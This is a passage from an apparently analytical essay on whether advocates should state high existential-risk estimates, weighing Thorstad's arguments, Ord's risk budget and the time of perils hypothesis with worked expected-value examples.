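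Elga and colleagues' experiments, in which 2,072 people divided a budget among imaginary disasters, also suggest that people pay more attention to whether they can reduce a danger than to how likely it is. The researchers fitted a simple rule to participants' choices in the first experiment and to the best possible choices. Participants gave about 80% of the ideal weight to how much money would help, but only about 27% to the chance of surviving each disaster.

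These participants did not give up on preventing the most likely disasters, as fatalists might have. When the instructions described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen, the weight they gave to survival fell to about a tenth of the ideal. But participants had to spend the whole budget, so their choices do not show whether a higher risk would have made them want to spend more on prevention, or nothing at all.

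## What advocates have reason to say

Vanderbilt University's 2023 account of Thorstad's work contains the advice to stop arguing that existential risk is high. The experiments give little support to the idea that high estimates make people give up, so this advice depends mainly on the dialectical flip. The account also reports Thorstad's view that AI researchers who publicly warn of extinction may be undercutting the case for preventing it.

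### The strategic argument

As advice about how to address a particular audience, the argument goes like this:

1. Given what the audience believes about later centuries, a higher estimate of existential risk lowers the value of reducing it.
2. The audience will reason this way, so it will give the work a lower priority if it accepts a higher estimate.
3. Advocates want the audience to give the work a high priority.
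4. Therefore, advocates should not argue that the risk is high.

The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that advocates should say whatever gets their cause a higher priority.

### Which audiences the arithmetic fits

Whether a higher estimate lowers the value of reducing risk depends on what the audience cares about and which centuries the estimate covers. The table shows how an audience that changes its risk estimate should revise the value it puts on cutting this century's risk by a tenth. In the last column, every century has the same value.

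| Old belief | New belief | Value to people alive today | Value counting future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in every century | 20% this century, 2% afterwards | About 10 times as high | 10 times as high |
| 2% in every century | 20% in every century | About 10 times as high | The same |
| 20% in every century | 20% this century, 0.1% afterwards | About the same | 200 times as high |

None of these changes lowers the value of the work. A higher risk estimate lowers it if the estimate applies to every century and later centuries are worth more than this one. If value grows linearly, for example, the last entry in the middle row becomes a tenth. The strategic argument therefore applies to people who care about the far future, expect it to be much better or more populous than the present, and think the danger will last. Some philosophers and large donors may fit that description, but most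 people who hear a warning about AI or pandemics probably don't.

The bottom row matters more to an advocate addressing people like these. Persuading them that the danger will pass raises the value they place on the work far more than any estimate of this century's risk could.

### Whether audiences reason this way

Thorstad himself has described evidence that they don't. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he called arguments for existential risk from AI "incredibly impactful". He said that movements such as effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, to AI safety from work such as saving lives for $5,000 each. The host counted about $180 million in AI safety spending in 2024, so "billions" looks too high for AI safety alone.

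Effective altruists are unusually willing to act on expected value calculations, so they should have been the audience most likely to be put off by high risk estimates, but these donors gave more. Some may have believed that the danger will pass and reasoned correctly from that belief, while others may never have thought about later centuries.

Donors who have not thought about risk in later centuries put an advocate in an awkward position. Suppose a donor cares about the far future, vaguely assumes that the world will always be dangerous, and gives money because the risk this century is 20%. The high estimate persuades this donor only because they have not noticed that constant danger would make a long future unlikely, and so make preventing extinction now less valuable. Quoting a lower figure would not correct that mistake, so the advocate would have to discuss the risk in later centuries.

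### The same problem for sceptics

Arguing that existential risk is low can also work against the person making the case. A sceptic who wants a donor to buy bed nets might persuade the donor that the risk is 0.2% per century rather than 20%. If the donor expects value to grow linearly, a 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 50v instead of 0.5v, where v is the value of this century, so the sceptic has made reducing existential risk look a hundred times more valuable.

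Thorstad has this problem too, because he also argues that existential risk is lower than many advocates think. One of his papers criticises the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. He can consistently say both that the risk is low and that reducing it would be worth less if it were high. He could make the first point to people who care about present lives and the second to pessimists who care about the far future.

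But the two arguments do not combine as well as Thorstad might like. He told Into AI Safety that he is writing a book that brings together many modest challenges to longtermism, in the hope that they will add up to a strong case. For readers who expect cubic growth, lowering the assumed risk from 20% to 2% in every century makes a 10% cut in this century's risk about 1,200 times as valuable. That restores three of the orders of magnitude that the argument from background risk had removed.

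### The risk and beliefs about it

Advocates usually want people to prioritise reducing existential risk because they think this would do a great deal of good. How much good it would do depends on how dangerous the world is, and an argument changes only what people believe about the danger. For example, if the risk is 20%, persuading everybody that it is 2% would not make the future any longer.

Understating the risk would lead people to make worse decisions, but whether they pay too much or too little depends on the risk in later centuries. If the risk is really 20% in every century and value grows linearly, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.5v. A donor who believes the risk is always 2% will value the cut at 5v and may pay ten times too much for it. If the risk is really 20% this century and 0.1% afterwards, the cut is worth 20v, but a donor who thinks this century's risk is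 only 2% will value it at 2v and may not pay enough.

An advocate who thinks the risk will always be high and accepts Thorstad's arithmetic therefore has a reason to reconsider their priorities, but no good reason to keep them while hiding the belief that counts against them.

Advocates can't mention every relevant fact, so they have to choose what to emphasise. A biosecurity campaigner asking a hospital to buy better masks has no need to discuss the total risk of extinction. An omission is misleading when it gives the audience a false belief that affects its decision. Suppose the same campaigner asks a longtermist donor for money, using Ord's estimates and assuming they hold in every century. The total risk per century is one in six with AI and about 7.4% without it. Leaving AI out would therefore make a one-century biosecurity programme look more than twice as valuable as the campaigner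 believes it to be.

In the Vanderbilt account, Thorstad recommends "balanced and moderate approaches" and "an avoidance of panic and exaggeration", which is milder than advising advocates to stop arguing that risks are high. Ord gives similar advice in *The Precipice*, warning that people already tend to dismiss talk of existential risk as hyperbole. This is good advice whether or not the flip is correct, but an advocate can follow it and still say that the risk is one in six.

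### The consistency challenge

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether any leading longtermist or organisation had properly answered Thorstad. A commenter called JWS knew of no major published reply, and challenged people who work on AI safety. Many of them are very pessimistic about alignment, the task of giving AI systems aims that match human ones. JWS asked why those who also care mainly about the far future don't leave technical AI safety and donate to the Against Malaria Foundation.

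Advocates could answer that the danger is temporary, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. But one of the main reasons for believing this is that an aligned superintelligence would protect people from everything else, and these advocates doubt that anyone will align it. JWS wondered whether longtermists believe the hypothesis because they need it to justify work they had already chosen. As JWS acknowledged, the challenge doesn't apply to people who are not impartial longtermists, which would include anyone who works on AI safety mainly for the sake of people alive today.

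The best reply is that pessimism about alignment is consistent with the time of perils hypothesis. Pessimism about alignment concerns how likely people are to survive the arrival of superhuman AI, while the hypothesis is about what happens if they do. Similarly, a surgeon could consistently believe that an operation kills nine patients in ten and permanently cures the tenth, and would then have an excellent reason to make it safer.

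The two beliefs also have a common source. Alignment pessimists fear superhuman AI because they think nobody could stop it. If they are right about its power, an AI with good aims could probably stop almost anything else. *Time of perils*, a forum reference entry that cites Shulman, gives another reason to expect risk to fall: the world will probably keep changing until it reaches some stable condition. That condition could be terrible, so this is a stronger reason to expect change to end than to expect a good future.

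The reply works only if people survive because somebody has solved the alignment problem. Some pessimists think solving it is hopeless for now and want to stop the development of superhuman AI instead. Suppose their efforts raise the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point. If survivors had an even chance of a future with a risk of 0.01% per century, that increase would be worth about 50v. But if they survived because of a ban that had a 10% chance of failing fatally in every later century, it would be worth only 0.1v. A longtermist who relies entirely on a ban therefore needs to explain how it could last, or how people would use the time to make AI safe.

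The suspicion about motives is harder to answer. In the 1990s Sagan was already writing about a time of perils, so longtermists did not invent the idea to escape Thorstad's objection. They could still be more confident in it than the evidence justifies, and one way to check is to see whether they also accept it when it is inconvenient. Greaves and MacAskill use asteroid monitoring as a cautious example of work with large long-term benefits. David T, another commenter in the discussion that Mathers started, pointed out that asteroid surveys may matter for only about three decades if AI is about to become extremely powerful. Someone who defends AI safety work because AI will soon protect everybody should therefore value asteroid surveys less, along with any institution meant to guard against such dangers for centuries.

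JWS also asked organisations that rely on longtermist arguments to publish their models, including how long they expect the danger to last, how much their work would reduce it and what evidence they have. This is reasonable, because an organisation that had written down its credence in later safety, and its reasons, would find it harder to adjust that credence to suit each new objection.

### Four ways to make the case

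An advocate who believes the risk is high could quote a lower figure, avoid figures, talk only about people alive today, or give the high figure and explain why the danger could pass.

Quoting a figure lower than one believes is dishonest, and it also weakens the case for reducing risk among people who think mainly about those alive today. It may not help much with longtermists either. *High risk, low reward* describes a dilemma in which the more optimistic longtermists are about the future, the harder it is to find practical ways to improve it. An advocate whose honest estimate is low should say so, and their case may not be much weaker for it. Thorstad himself thinks that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be frightening on many moral views.

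Advocates are sometimes sensible to avoid figures, since the estimates are judgements and arguing about whether the risk is 10% or 20% can distract from what to do about it. A city council doesn't need the probability of extinction to decide whether to monitor waste water for new diseases, but a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria does, and will have to guess it if the advocate gives no estimate.

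Appealing to the benefits for people alive today reaches the widest audience and requires no assumptions about later centuries. It is honest if the advocate thinks those benefits are enough to justify the project, even if the advocate's main reason is the far future. But it supports only projects that save present lives at a reasonable cost. Someone who raised money this way and spent it on bunkers for a handful of survivors would have misled the donors. JWS thinks organisations whose work still depends on longtermism should say so publicly, which seems right where longtermism changes how they would spend the money.

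The remaining option is to say which period the estimate covers, how much of the danger comes from something that happens only once, and what could reduce the rest. This takes longer to explain, but it gives an audience concerned with the far future what it needs to decide. Explaining only why the danger from AI might pass would leave out an important part of the case, since on Ord's figures the other dangers would still mean a short future if they recurred every century.

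### Existential security and the risk budget

Ord's plan for the rest of the danger is to reach existential security, which he defines as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low" (quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*). To get there, humanity has to survive the immediate danger and set up lasting safeguards against later ones. Ord compares these tasks to fighting the latest fire and making changes so that fire is never again a serious threat.

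Ord does not think the risk has to fall to zero. He proposes a strict budget for the total risk over humanity's whole future, which each generation would draw on sparingly because nobody can replace what has been spent. Suppose the risk is 1% in one century, 0.9% in the next, 0.81% in the one after, and so on, falling by a tenth each time. These risks add up to

1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + ... = 1%/(1 − 0.9) = 10%

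The chance of surviving all of them is slightly over 90%, however many centuries pass. The post adds that the risk need not keep falling if it starts low enough. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

Ord estimates this century's risk at one in six, which is more than the entire budget in his example. A pessimist who starts at 20% therefore needs risk to fall much faster at first. If it fell by only a tenth each century, humanity would have about a 12% chance of surviving indefinitely, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add 0.3 percentage points to that chance. If risk instead fell to 1% next century and then followed Ord's schedule, the chance would be about 72% and the same cut would add 1.8 points, making work on this century's risk six times as valuable.

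Ord thinks people may be able to keep lowering the risk without constantly increasing their effort, because some achievements would help for many centuries and there may be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover.

Thorstad doubts that so many generations would cooperate. Each would have to make sacrifices mainly for later ones, people are often impatient and only moderately altruistic, and no generation can punish its descendants for taking risks. He calculates that if the present generation runs a one in ten risk and the aim is an average of one in a million, at least 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. That calculation is too harsh, because once people have survived this century, their chance of lasting depends only on the risks still ahead of them. It would still be difficult to get each generation to keep to its share, however, and Ord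 agrees that people often overlook the need to keep risk down after reducing it. He has suggested a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a diminishing share of the risk budget. Thorstad asks what limits there are on binding people who had no say in the agreement.

Having a budget is only weak evidence that people will keep to it, so an advocate who presents one still has to say how likely they think it is to succeed. But a budget also shows that later risk, which the models mostly treat as fixed, depends partly on what people do. Suppose two dangerous centuries each carry a 20% risk, and there is a 10% chance that the risk then falls to 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16v, while raising the chance of the later fall from 10% to 11% would be worth about 64v. Nobody knows how much effort raising that chance would take, but an advocate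 who is pessimistic about later centuries has a strong reason to talk about lasting safeguards as well as the danger in this one.
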